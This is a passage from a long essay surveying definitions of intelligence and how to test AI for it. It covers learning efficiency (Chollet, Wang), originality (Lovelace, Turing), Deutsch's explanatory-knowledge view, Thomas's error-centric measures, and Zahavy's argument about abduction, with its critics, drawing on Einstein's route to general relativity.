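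Working out the size of the number is harder. We can't use the token count of the training data, because most of the text is irrelevant to any given task. We would need to know how much of the shortest solution is already in the weights, and nobody knows the shortest program for writing a good legal brief, let alone how to find pieces of it among a trillion weights.

Chollet's practical answer was to choose tasks that require very little knowledge. As Vahdati and colleagues explain, the ARC puzzles draw only on abilities that developmental psychologists have identified as basic, such as recognising objects, goals, small numbers and simple shapes. Everyone has these, so testers can compare people and machines without measuring those abilities. This guarantees that no solver lacks the necessary knowledge, but a developer can still give a model much more by training it on huge numbers of similar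 puzzles, as the 2025 winners did. Wang also thinks the puzzles depend too heavily on vision to suit a system with other senses.

Another approach is to compare systems with similar prior knowledge. If two versions of a program differ only in how they learn, their training history can't explain why one learns faster. Wang considers such comparisons more reliable than those between unrelated systems, though the rankings may still differ from task to task. It also helps to test very small systems. One ARC entry that Vahdati and colleagues describe has only 76,000 weights and trains on individual puzzles instead of a large body of text, so it has little room for hidden knowledge. Neither approach yields a score for the large models that people argue about most.

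People have priors too, produced by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Chollet's formula counts these in P, which includes whatever relevant knowledge a person is born with but not the years of natural selection it took to produce. One could see pretraining as the machine's equivalent of evolution, but it would be wrong to object that the formula counts a model's inherited knowledge and ignores a baby's.

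A baby can also inherit only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 2 million megabytes, more than 2,500 times as much. These figures are capacities and don't measure how much of the content is relevant to a particular task. Still, a pretrained model's weights can contain the details of contract law or organic chemistry, which no genome could.

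Wang gives a further reason to resist the analogy between pretraining and evolution. In evolution, changes arise without regard to experience and selection then keeps some of them, whereas an individual's experience determines how it changes when it learns. Pretraining is more like learning, because it adjusts the weights in response to each batch of text. It therefore seems fair to count pretraining as experience when judging how fast a model learns, even though nobody can say exactly how much of it to count.

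### Children, memorisers and learning curves

Chen also objects that defining intelligence as learning efficiency would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up, since many studies find that children learn better than adults. Allowing for prior knowledge strengthens the objection, because an adult who struggles with Italian already knows far more about language than a child does. Defenders could reply that learning efficiency should be measured across many tasks, and that children may have an advantage in only some of them, such as acquiring an accent. They could also point out that fluid intelligence declines during adulthood on conventional tests. But the objection still has some force, because fluid intelligence rises throughout childhood and few people would accept a definition that ranked a typical four-year-old above a typical graduate.

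Chen also argues that the definition would make machines far more intelligent than people, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. This objection doesn't apply to Chollet's version, which gives no credit for memorising. Chen's complaint that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing doesn't apply either. Chollet divides by the amount of relevant data, so a system that needs an unlimited amount would score close to zero.

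Chen's better objection is that the definition wrongly assumes a constant rate of learning. Chen imagines two students, one of whom learns quickly but slows down after mastering 90 percent of the material, while the other starts slowly but is faster from that point on. The criticism is fair to Wang, who treats the rate as roughly constant for an adaptive system. Chollet's formula doesn't assume a constant rate, but it requires us to choose a skill level, and that choice can decide the ranking. The first student may rank higher if the required level is 80 percent, and the second if it is 99 percent. Anyone who reports a single figure for learning speed should therefore state the level the learner had to reach.

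### Learning without adding anything

Learning speed seems to leave out something important if we think of intelligence as what allowed people to work out the causes of disease or the laws of motion. A student might master every course quickly and never discover anything. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker grants that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

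ARC Prize replies that an intelligence that can speed up innovation must first be able to acquire skills, form abstractions and reason generally. This is plausible for a researcher in a new field, who has no textbook and must learn from a few failed experiments. But many quick learners never become discoverers, so discovery must require more than learning speed. Learning speed may not always be necessary either, since a system that learns very little from each attempt could still find something new if its owners can afford enough attempts.

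## Intelligence as the creation of new knowledge

The demand that a machine should produce something new is older than electronic computers. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. Lovelace thought it might compose music of any complexity if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could process. But she also wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", because it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, if a machine produced a new tune, the originality would belong to whoever wrote the rules, much as Chollet credits the engineers with the intelligence behind a hand-written chess program.

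### Surprising the designer

Turing answered Lovelace's objection in 1950. If the objection means that machines can never surprise us, he wrote, it is false, because they often surprised him, usually when he had calculated carelessly. He thought people found the objection convincing because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He also doubted that human originality is so different, since a person's original work may have grown from something they were taught.

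Surprise is a weak criterion, because a pocket calculator can surprise anyone who is bad at mental arithmetic. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) proposed a stricter one in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. A system passes their Lovelace test if it produces something and its human designer cannot explain how it did so. They preferred this to the Turing test, which they thought encouraged programmers to build systems that rely on trickery.

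One problem with this test is that the verdict depends on what the designers can explain as well as on what the system does. If two teams built identical programs that wrote identical poems, but one team understood its program better, the same poem would pass for one team and fail for the other. Language models make this problem worse. Their developers know the training procedure but can't trace most individual answers through billions of weights, so a model might pass by getting a sum wrong in a way no one can explain. We also wouldn't think Mozart less original if neuroscientists worked out how his brain composed.

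The computer scientist Mark Riedl complained that the original Lovelace test had no clear or measurable parameters. According to R&D World, his Lovelace 2.0 test lets a judge set constraints on what the system must create, without deciding whether the result is surprising. The judge might ask for a story set in a lighthouse in which nobody speaks. This version is easier to apply, but the judge supplies much of the idea, and Ada Lovelace had already granted that a machine might compose to instructions.

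### Conjecture and criticism

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, puts more weight on explanation than on surprise. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and that any AGI must have it. A sailor can predict high water from a table of past tides, but needs an explanation based on the moon's gravity to work out what would happen if the moon were farther away. Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. Even a small change to the theory of gravity soon gives the wrong tides, whereas a story about a sea god's moods would fit any tides.

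Deutsch's account of how people create explanations comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. On this account, people notice a problem, guess at explanations, and then criticise and test the guesses, rather than extracting theories from observations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that even imitation works this way. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with kindling has to guess what each action is for, and most first guesses will be wrong. Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, can be used to compare existing guesses but not to create new ones.

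Creating new knowledge includes choosing which problem to work on. Deutsch points out that chess programs have improved since Turing's first design in 1948 by concentrating ever more narrowly on moves likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move, or lose interest and invent another game. Deutsch regards goals as ideas that people create and revise, like any others. He concludes that developers will never get an AGI by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. In a talk that Siskin summarises in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch called AI the opposite of AGI.

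This conclusion is in tension with Deutsch's own account of human origins. He argues that the ability to innovate gave early humans almost no evolutionary advantage, because for hundreds of thousands of years hardly anyone innovated. The advantage came from copying complicated behaviour faithfully, which required creativity. So a process that selected for good imitation produced minds that could choose their own goals. Pretraining also rewards good imitation of human text. It doesn't follow that language models have become creative in the same way, but Deutsch's account makes that harder to rule out on principle.

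### Definitions based on error

Marcus Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, turns these ideas into formal definitions. Knowledge is information that helps to cause its own survival, through copying or retention, so the genes for good camouflage count. Explanatory knowledge has to meet three further conditions. It comes from a cycle of conjecture, criticism and error correction, it supports reasoning about what would happen if someone intervened, and it accounts for observations by proposing mechanisms that nobody has observed directly. Thomas then distinguishes

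- intelligence, which is any measure of how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge;
- competence, which is any measure of how well a system uses explanatory knowledge to solve problems; and
- AGI, which is a non-biological system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without any limit except the laws of physics.

Defining intelligence as an efficiency brings this criterion close to learning speed. Chollet also divides what a system achieves by what it uses. But Chollet gives credit for generalising to tasks that someone else has chosen, and Thomas gives it for new explanations. Thomas's "explanatory creation rate" makes the comparison clearer:

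ECR = (1 / cost) × Σ over new conjectures *c* of [ D(*c*) × Σ over tests τ of *s*(τ) × H(*c*, τ) ]

The resources used can be time, computing or data. A conjecture is new if it does not follow logically from what the system already knew. D(*c*) is 1 if the conjecture changes the system's account of what an intervention would do, and 0 otherwise. H(*c*, τ) is 1 if the conjecture passes test τ and 0 if it fails. The severity of the test, *s*(τ), ranges from 0 to 1.

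Suppose a laboratory spends 10 units finding out why patients on a hospital ward keep falling ill. Its conjecture that the water carries bacteria implies that closing the taps would help, and it survives tests of severity 0.9 and 0.6. The laboratory also builds a statistical model that accurately predicts who will fall ill next but has no bearing on how to prevent it. The conjecture contributes 1.5 and the statistical model nothing, so the score is 1.5 / 10 = 0.15. A laboratory that did the same work for 5 units would score 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

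Thomas gives two more measures, one for the "what if" questions a system becomes able to answer and one for changes to its causal models that hold up under criticism. He means all three as idealised illustrations rather than finished tests. Still, the creation rate excludes whatever follows logically from earlier knowledge, as theorems follow from axioms. Someone who already accepted the axioms would score zero for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and Euclid would score zero for most of the *Elements*. Pure mathematics also has no interventions, so D would be zero anyway. The formula suits experimental science, but a good deal of the evidence about AI comes from mathematics.

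Thomas believes that many current AI systems have high competence and low intelligence. One argument for this is that a network's architecture, vocabulary and maximum prompt length fix the family of models it can become. Training selects a member of that family without enlarging it, so some errors can't be corrected however much data the network gets. This argument seems to overlook how new ideas can develop without a change in architecture. The basic plan of the human brain did not change when people began to think about genes or electrons, and they did much of the new thinking on paper. Similarly, a model can test a new idea with its weights fixed by writing and running a program that contains a new variable. Thomas would reply that engineers, not the model, supplied those tools, but most scientists also rely on tools they didn't invent, including paper.

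Thomas's other argument is that a chatbot may show "borrowed intelligence", which comes from the person using it. When a person and a chatbot seem to discover something together, the person may have asked the revealing questions, spotted the mistakes and kept the promising lines of thought. Readers then see the successful conversation and none of the failed ones. The argument applies less to an agent that makes its own attempts, tests them and discards the failures without help.

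### Quantum gravity as a test

In September 2025 Deutsch agreed that a particular piece of evidence would change his mind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was at the publisher Axel Springer's Berlin headquarters to collect an award. As TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* recounts, the host asked Altman about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

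Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. In the version quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, the model could also explain how it had done so, which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on that one. Asked whether this would make the model an AGI, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

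Six years earlier Deutsch had written that an AGI could have no fixed, testable criterion of success, and that testing a program while trying to turn it into an AGI might do harm. But he also expected us to recognise an AGI when we saw one, and Altman's example fits that expectation because nobody would be training GPT-8 to pass it. The story matters because of how Deutsch thinks we recognise intelligence in each other. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and does not mechanically turn prompts into output.

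The story is also the easiest part to fake. A language model can write a plausible account of why it chose a problem even if an employee assigned it, so judges would have to compare the account with records of the work. Windows Central raises a different objection, that a system might solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other topics. Deutsch can answer that the capacity to explain is universal, so one great explanation is enough. That may be true of people, but whether it is true of machines is part of what we want to find out. By November 2026 AI systems had helped produce a candidate theory of quantum gravity, though VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that human researchers still set the research agenda.

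### The student and the researcher

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, reached a similar view from his own career. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he describes getting top marks throughout school, where he could predict the exam questions, and then finding as a doctoral student that he was a mediocre researcher. He could only come up with minor variations on what was already in books, and he found it hard to question what he had learned. He suspects that being good at school was part of the problem.

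Wolf was responding to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. He expected "yes-men on servers" instead. The hardest AI exams of the time had definite answers that their writers already knew, whereas Copernicus proposed that the earth goes round the sun when nearly every authority disagreed. Wolf wanted tests of whether a model can challenge its training data, build a general proposal from small hints, and ask questions that lead to new research. He suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it could not have read about, which is close to what people now call the Einstein test.

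He oversimplifies his historical examples. Biologists noticed CRISPR's odd DNA repeats in the 1980s but established their role in bacterial immunity only in 2007. Scientists had therefore known CRISPR as an immune system for five years, not the 25 he says, when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Learning what the system did came shortly before the new idea for using it, and probably made that idea possible.

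Wolf also wrote in March 2025 that language models had not yet created any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That claim is now out of date, but his main argument allowed for the kind of success that followed. He expected AI to produce a mathematical proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said beforehand that it would not count as a breakthrough on Einstein's level. It is therefore hard to accuse him of changing his standard afterwards. He took the same view of "move 37", which astonished experts when the program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. His reason was that AlphaGo was still solving a problem defined by the rules of Go. He considered inventing a game as good as Go a harder achievement, and repeated the comparison to Fortune (2025) that June.

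The standard may be too high, though. Many great scientists became famous for answering questions other people had asked. Andrew Wiles did not come up with Fermat's Last Theorem, but few would say his proof of it lacked originality.

### Learning without discovering, and the reverse

Wolf's contrast gives two of the four possible combinations of learning speed and discovery.

| Case | Learns quickly? | Creates knowledge new to the world? |
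|---|---|---|
| Excellent student | Yes | No |
| Slow but original researcher | No | Yes |
| Evolution or blind search | No | Yes, without explanations |
| Quick and original researcher | Yes | Yes |

Charles Darwin, who wrote in his autobiography that he had no great quickness of apprehension, is a fair example of the slow but original researcher. A test that gave him an afternoon to master a new puzzle might have ranked him below many people who never had an original idea.

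Blind search separates new knowledge from intelligence even further. Imagine a robot that tests molecules at random until one kills a certain bacterium. If one molecule in a million works, the robot will need about a million attempts on average, and the last attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first because the robot learns nothing from its failures. Evolution does better because successful variants survive and later changes build on them, but it can still take a vast number of generations. It produced moulds that made penicillin long before Alexander Fleming noticed the substance's effect in 1928.

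Thomas says that evolution creates knowledge but not explanatory knowledge, and so has no intelligence. If any new and useful information counted, evolution would be among the most intelligent processes on earth. Excluding it matches how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence", but requiring explanations makes the criterion harder to apply. It is easy to check whether a molecule works by testing it on bacteria. Checking whether the system that found it also had an explanation would require asking the system how changes to the molecule would affect the result, and then making those changes.

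A quick and original researcher meets both criteria, and would rank above Darwin on Thomas's creation rate if both reached the same explanation. Someone waiting for a cure would also prefer the quicker researcher. But speed is irrelevant to whether a system can create explanations at all.

### New to whom?

Much of the disagreement about whether a system has created something new comes from the word "new", which has at least three senses. A result can be new to the system, new to the world, or new in a form that others can use. A pupil who works out that there are infinitely many primes has found something new to her, although Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago. Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a proof of his Last Theorem but never wrote it down. If he had one, it may have been new to the world, but nobody could learn from it. The Riemann proof is new to the world, but mathematicians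 and philosophers dispute whether others can use it.

Wolf's contrast between the excellent student and the researcher depends on which sense of "new" we use. Deutsch believes that children learn their first language by making guesses and criticising them, so they create knowledge that every adult around them already has. Thomas similarly says that a student who masters Newtonian mechanics gains the ability to answer new "what if" questions. If knowledge only has to be new to the learner, an excellent student who understands the course instead of memorising it is creating knowledge all the time. The student falls short of the researcher only if the knowledge must be new to the world.

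Novelty to the system is probably the best guide to what the system can do, since a pupil who works out a proof alone has done the same reasoning whether or not Euclid found it first. It is also the hardest kind of novelty to establish for a language model, because the result may have leaked into its training data. Novelty to the world largely avoids this problem if someone searches the literature carefully, but it depends partly on luck and timing, since another laboratory may have published the same idea a week earlier.

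### Capacity and record

One objection to the criterion is that most people would fail it, because few ever discover anything new to the world. A definition that denied intelligence to nearly everyone would not meet Carnap's test of similarity to ordinary use.

Deutsch replies that the criterion concerns what people are capable of, whatever they have actually done. In Sana Labs' interview *David Deutsch*, he says that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must have been able to create explanatory knowledge because they could not have made their technology without it. Yet for most of prehistory a typical generation invented nothing. He blames cultures that punished any departure from custom so thoroughly that people became unable to consider one. This is speculative, and Deutsch acknowledges that the writer Matt Ridley gives more weight to population size, but doesn't think it has ever been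 the main factor. His reply doesn't depend on which of them is right. A child from a society with no tradition of science can grow up to be a physicist elsewhere, so a society's lack of discoveries doesn't show that its people are unable to make them.

A record also depends on other people's recognition. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) describes a colleague who denied that AI could be creative because it had never posed a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström answered that a mathematical question takes years to acquire such prestige, while the best models had been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. His answer is enough to reject the colleague's standard, but one could still reasonably ask whether mathematicians find any of the models' questions interesting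 now.

Judging intelligence by capacity lets ordinary people count as intelligent, but it also weakens the case against machines. If a thousand generations without an invention did not show that our ancestors were incapable of inventing, a few years without a great new question cannot show that a language model is incapable of asking one. Deutsch would say that the cases differ because we know our ancestors had brains like ours, whereas developers have built AI systems to pursue fixed goals. The argument then depends on a theory of what such training can produce, and that theory needs its own evidence. Success is easier to interpret, because one clear case of a model finding a new explanation by itself would show that the model and every identical copy have the capacity.

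## Intelligence as reasoning from first principles

Some people make first-principles reasoning their criterion of intelligence because it matters most where there is no precedent to adapt. The phrase covers both deriving conclusions from given premises and finding the premises, or replacing them when they fail. A system may have one of these abilities without the other.

### From Aristotle to battery packs

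Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, written in the fourth century BC, describes scientific knowledge as the product of demonstration, which derives a conclusion from premises that are "true, primary, immediate". A primary premise cannot be derived from anything more basic. If every premise needed its own demonstration, no demonstration could begin, so Aristotle concluded that demonstration cannot supply its own starting points. He thought people reach them by induction from what they perceive, and grasp them by a faculty that translators call intuition. The distinction between reasoning from such premises and finding them is therefore as old as the idea of first principles. Aristotle also thought that intuition was always true, which few scientists would now say about the premises of a theory.

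In technology, the phrase owes much of its popularity to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Acquisition Talk's *Elon Musk recommends reasoning from first principles* (2020) quotes his advice to "boil things down to their fundamental truths and reason up from there". The alternative is reasoning by analogy, which Musk describes as copying other people with slight variations. In *Entrepreneur Elon Musk Talks About his Background in Physics*, a 2013 interview with the American Physical Society, he says people have to reason by analogy for most of their lives because first-principles thinking takes a lot of mental effort.

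Musk's usual example is the battery pack. Packs cost about $600 per kilowatt-hour, and people assumed they would stay expensive because they always had been. But the raw materials cost only about $80, so the other $520 pays for turning them into a battery. This deduction is sound and shows where to look for savings, but concluding that anyone can achieve them requires a further premise about manufacturing.

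Musk takes his basic premises from established physics. In Swyx Mixtape's *First Principles Thinking [Elon Musk]* he describes reasoning up from an "axiomatic base" of the truths we are surest of, and checking conclusions against it. He says he has never met anyone who could break physics. Einstein came close by replacing part of that base. An engineer can be excellent at reasoning from established premises without ever trying to replace them.

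### Three kinds of inference

In a letter to Maurice Solovine, Einstein sketched how a scientist jumps from sense experience to axioms, deduces statements from them, and checks those statements against experience. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who worked on its theorem-proving system AlphaProof, uses this sketch in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) to argue that large language models (LLMs) can make the deductions but not the jump.

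To say what kind of reasoning the jump is, Zahavy turns to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided inference into three kinds.

| Inference | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | A result | Rain wets the lawn, and it rained last night, so the lawn is wet. |
| Induction | Cases and results | A rule | The lawn was wet after each of thirty rainy nights, so rain wets the lawn. |
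| Abduction | A rule and a surprising result | A case, or a new rule | The lawn is wet, and rain wets lawns, so perhaps it rained. |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. The abduction in the table, for example, would be wrong if a neighbour had left a sprinkler on. But Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea", in a passage that *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes.

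The lawn example is an easy kind of abduction because rain was already a known possible cause. Doctors do something similar when they match symptoms to a known disease. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose among known explanations in this way. His claim is about explanations that nobody has yet put into words, so it depends almost entirely on the "or a new rule" part of the table. A model's success at diagnosing patients is therefore little evidence against his claim.

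### How Einstein reached general relativity

Zahavy's case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because physicists had so little evidence that Newton's theory needed replacing. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and its one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers blamed the drift on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan, which was reasonable because a similar guess about Uranus's orbit had led them to Neptune.

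Einstein's reasons for looking further were mostly theoretical. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, unlike electromagnetism, which works through fields. This conflicts with special relativity (1905), which allows no influence to travel faster than light. In 1907, while writing a review of relativity, Einstein realized that someone falling freely from a roof feels no gravity, which he called the happiest thought of his life. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, just as they would under gravity. Einstein proposed that the effects of acceleration and gravity cannot be told apart in a small enough region, which is the equivalence principle.

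The principle explained an old coincidence. In Newton's theory a body has an inertial mass *m*ᵢ, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass *m*₉, which gravity pulls on. In a gravitational field of strength *g*, a falling body's acceleration *a* satisfies

*m*ᵢ*a* = *m*₉*g*

so all bodies fall alike only if the two masses are always equal. Experiments had confirmed that they were, to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gave no reason for it.

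Einstein needed eight more years to turn the principle into a theory. In 1912 and 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein found the right equations in November 1915, and they accounted for Mercury's orbit. Four years later, Arthur Eddington measured the bending of starlight near the sun.

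Zahavy argues that induction can't explain how Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle, because there was almost no error in the data to learn from. Deduction can't explain it either, because the principle was itself a premise. He attributes it instead to abduction, which Einstein performed by simulating physical sensations in his mind. Language models have descriptions of falling but no physical experience of it, so Zahavy concludes that they are "structurally incapable" of this abduction. He thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity, including the step that Einstein and Grossmann got wrong. He proposes giving AI systems world models, in the form of physically consistent simulations that they can act in. For example, a system must be able to cut a lift's cable and observe the result, not just watch a video of a lift.

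Data played a larger part in this history than this account suggests. Einstein wrote to a friend in December 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit. Experimenters had also published very precise measurements years earlier showing that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, and Einstein added the idea that this equality needed explaining.

### Does the jump need a body?

Even if Einstein's imagined sensations were essential to his discovery, other discoverers may have managed without them. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of *E* = *h*ν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and *h* is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot body should give off infinite energy at high frequencies. Under Planck's rule, a high-frequency unit requires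 more energy than is usually available, so the infinity disappears. Planck reached the rule through mathematics, without relying on imagined sensations.

That seems right, and it counts against the need for a body. Balani and Panda's further claim, that Planck had no dataset to compress, is much weaker, because Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements of radiation and then looked for assumptions that would yield it. They also mention a point made in a public reply to Zahavy, that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from quantum field theory and a hypothetical particle that carries gravity. So the equations can be reached without the elevator, but Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for, and quantum field theory didn't exist in 1915.

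Farmer (2026) argues in *Abduction Without a Body?* that even if creatures with bodies had to build the language and diagrams of physics, it doesn't follow that a reasoner needs a body to form a hypothesis with them. The reasoner needs to find the pattern hidden in the equations, and a good diagram can expose it.

Farmer supports this with one episode, in which someone gave an AI model a figure from a theory about the permanent traces that gravitational waves leave. The model proposed that the theory's central mathematical structure was the same as one that astronomers use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer points out that a single instance can refute a claim that models can never do something, though it doesn't show how often they succeed. This instance does so only if the model had not already learned the link from its training data. Farmer's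 definition of such a discovery requires that the prompt did not supply the link, but it does not rule out that the training data did. Zahavy could also object that recognising two known structures as the same falls short of inventing a new principle.

Balani and Panda themselves think that machines lack physical consequences for being wrong, rather than a body. In their view, a system will abandon a rule only if it faces such consequences, and a model with fixed weights faces none. But the infinite energy in Planck's equations had no physical consequences for him either. He found it intolerable because he wanted a theory that made sense, and a system might likewise be trained to reject contradictions without facing physical consequences for them.

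### "Cannot" or "had not"

Zahavy can't establish what language models are unable to do from a history of how one physicist made one discovery. He needs an argument about how the models work, and he offers two in addition to the argument that they lack a body.

One argument is that learning systems need an error to reduce, and Newton's theory left almost none. This argument works well for pretraining but less well for what a trained model does in a session. A model can read two theories and notice that they conflict, and Zahavy himself says that an AI could plausibly flag the clash between Maxwell's constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time. That clash is a kind of error signal, much closer to what bothered Einstein than any anomaly in the data.

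The other is that systems trained to predict often learn shortcuts instead of laws. Zahavy cites an experiment, also described in Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, in which researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' orbits accurately but had no internal representation of gravity, only a patchwork of regularities that happened to give the right paths. But this model was trained only to predict orbits. A language model that can write down a candidate law, run a program to test it and try another has options that the orbit model lacked.

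In January 2026, Zahavy could fairly say that no language model had produced a principle comparable to Einstein's. His argument that none ever could is much weaker, because it depends on assumptions about embodiment and training that his critics have good grounds to reject.

Showing that a model *has* made the jump is also difficult. According to Balani and Panda, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues think language models have only an "abductive appearance", because the texts they learn from are already full of other people's explanations. A fluent hypothesis might be a new inference or a blend of remembered ones. This is one reason to build vintage models, which train only on text from before a chosen date.

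### Prediction without principles

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, also think that AI has yet to match Einstein, but they attribute this to what developers have chosen to build. They divide the history of physics into three broad stages. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles without knowing any laws. Kepler found equations that fitted the planets' paths. Newton and Einstein then found principles from which such equations follow. They argue that AI has moved in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON searched data for explicit formulas, while the best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict extremely well without producing explicit laws.

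They then sort discoveries into three categories: new solutions or capabilities (A), new equations or laws (B), and new principles or mathematical frameworks (C). AI has many successes in A and some in B, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter. The human examples in C include calculus and field theory, but as of July 2026 the entry for AI was a question mark. By November, AI systems had helped produce a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which would belong in C only if it uses a new principle successfully.

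The reversal depends partly on which examples one picks, and Shalyt and colleagues call it a trend in the most visible work, not a law. GraphCast is also meant to predict the weather rather than explain it, so its lack of equations is not a failure at that task. The danger they point to is still real, and Djajadikerta gives a historical example. In the 1840s the physician William Farr found that cholera killed more people in low-lying parts of London, and he attributed this to bad air collecting there. The real cause was contaminated water from the Thames. A system trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak well, but the records contained no information about germs. John Snow, another London doctor, identified water as the cause by comparing households with different water suppliers. He got further than Farr because he collected different data, which an agent can sometimes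 do but a system that only makes predictions cannot.

Shalyt and colleagues, unlike Zahavy, see no fundamental limit on AI's creativity. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write, and the hard part is judging which new idea is worth years of work. Physicists seldom write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from. Lean cannot detect when its axioms need replacing, so Shalyt and colleagues suggest a counterpart in which an AI would propose temporary axioms, deduce the consequences, and revise the axioms whenever it met a contradiction. If that worked, it would supply the error signal that Zahavy says Einstein never had.

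### Discovery as compression

Zahavy's main opponent is the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued in 2008 that discovery is a form of data compression. On this view, a scientist looks for the shortest program that reproduces the observations, and the pleasure of discovery comes from watching a mass of data become simpler. One common way to measure the total length is

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of whatever data the hypothesis leaves unexplained. Suppose someone records a thousand positions of a falling ball at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in all. If the law of falling bodies takes 200 bits to state and each measurement error takes 3, the total drops to 3,200. (These numbers are invented.)

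If discovery is only compression, it requires no special jump, and a system that compresses well enough should eventually find new principles. Zahavy replies that such a system would not have found general relativity. Newton's theory left very little data unexplained, and adding a planet such as Vulcan to account for that data takes only a few numbers, whereas curved spacetime takes a great deal of new mathematics. He grants that the finished theory is elegant, but says that reaching it took years of working through more complicated ones.

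That last point counts against a search that accepts only immediate improvements. A different search could accept a longer description for a while, as Einstein did. The data to compress also include more than planetary orbits. A physicist in 1907 wanted one consistent account of gravity, motion and light, and treating the two masses as one quantity removes an unexplained coincidence. It is hard to say whether, before 1915, those simplifications would have shortened the description by more than the new geometry lengthened it, because nobody has done the calculation.

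Compression is more convincing as a way to choose between theories than as an account of where they come from. Djajadikerta notes that Hendrik Lorentz's theory, in which objects shrink as they move through an invisible ether, at first explained the known data about as well as special relativity did. Einstein's version needed only two postulates and no ether, and it later yielded *E* = *mc*². But J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, with electrons dotted through a ball of positive charge, was also simple, and it was wrong. Someone also has to think of two theories before anyone can compare their lengths, and Deutsch makes the same complaint about Bayesian updating.

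### Where human premises come from

People get their premises from earlier sources, as language models do, though critics often say that the models only recombine what they have read. Zahavy makes this complaint about the AI Scientist, a system that automates research from the first idea to the finished paper. But Aristotle opens the *Posterior Analytics* by saying that all teaching by argument, including in mathematics, starts from what the learner already knows. Einstein took the idea of a field from Maxwell, a suspicion of privileged frames of reference from Ernst Mach, and the geometry of curved spaces from Grossmann, who had it from earlier mathematicians. Darwin, as Djajadikerta points out, drew on Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics.

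Einstein and Darwin built on earlier work, so a definition of first-principles reasoning that rules this out would exclude them as well as machines. If we allow new combinations of existing ideas, we have to ask how distant those ideas were from each other and how much the result explains. Darwin applied an idea about human populations to every living thing, which is a greater achievement than a model applying a standard method to a neighbouring problem. This difference is one of degree, and it gives no reason to expect that text-trained systems can't do work like Darwin's.

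### A separate criterion?

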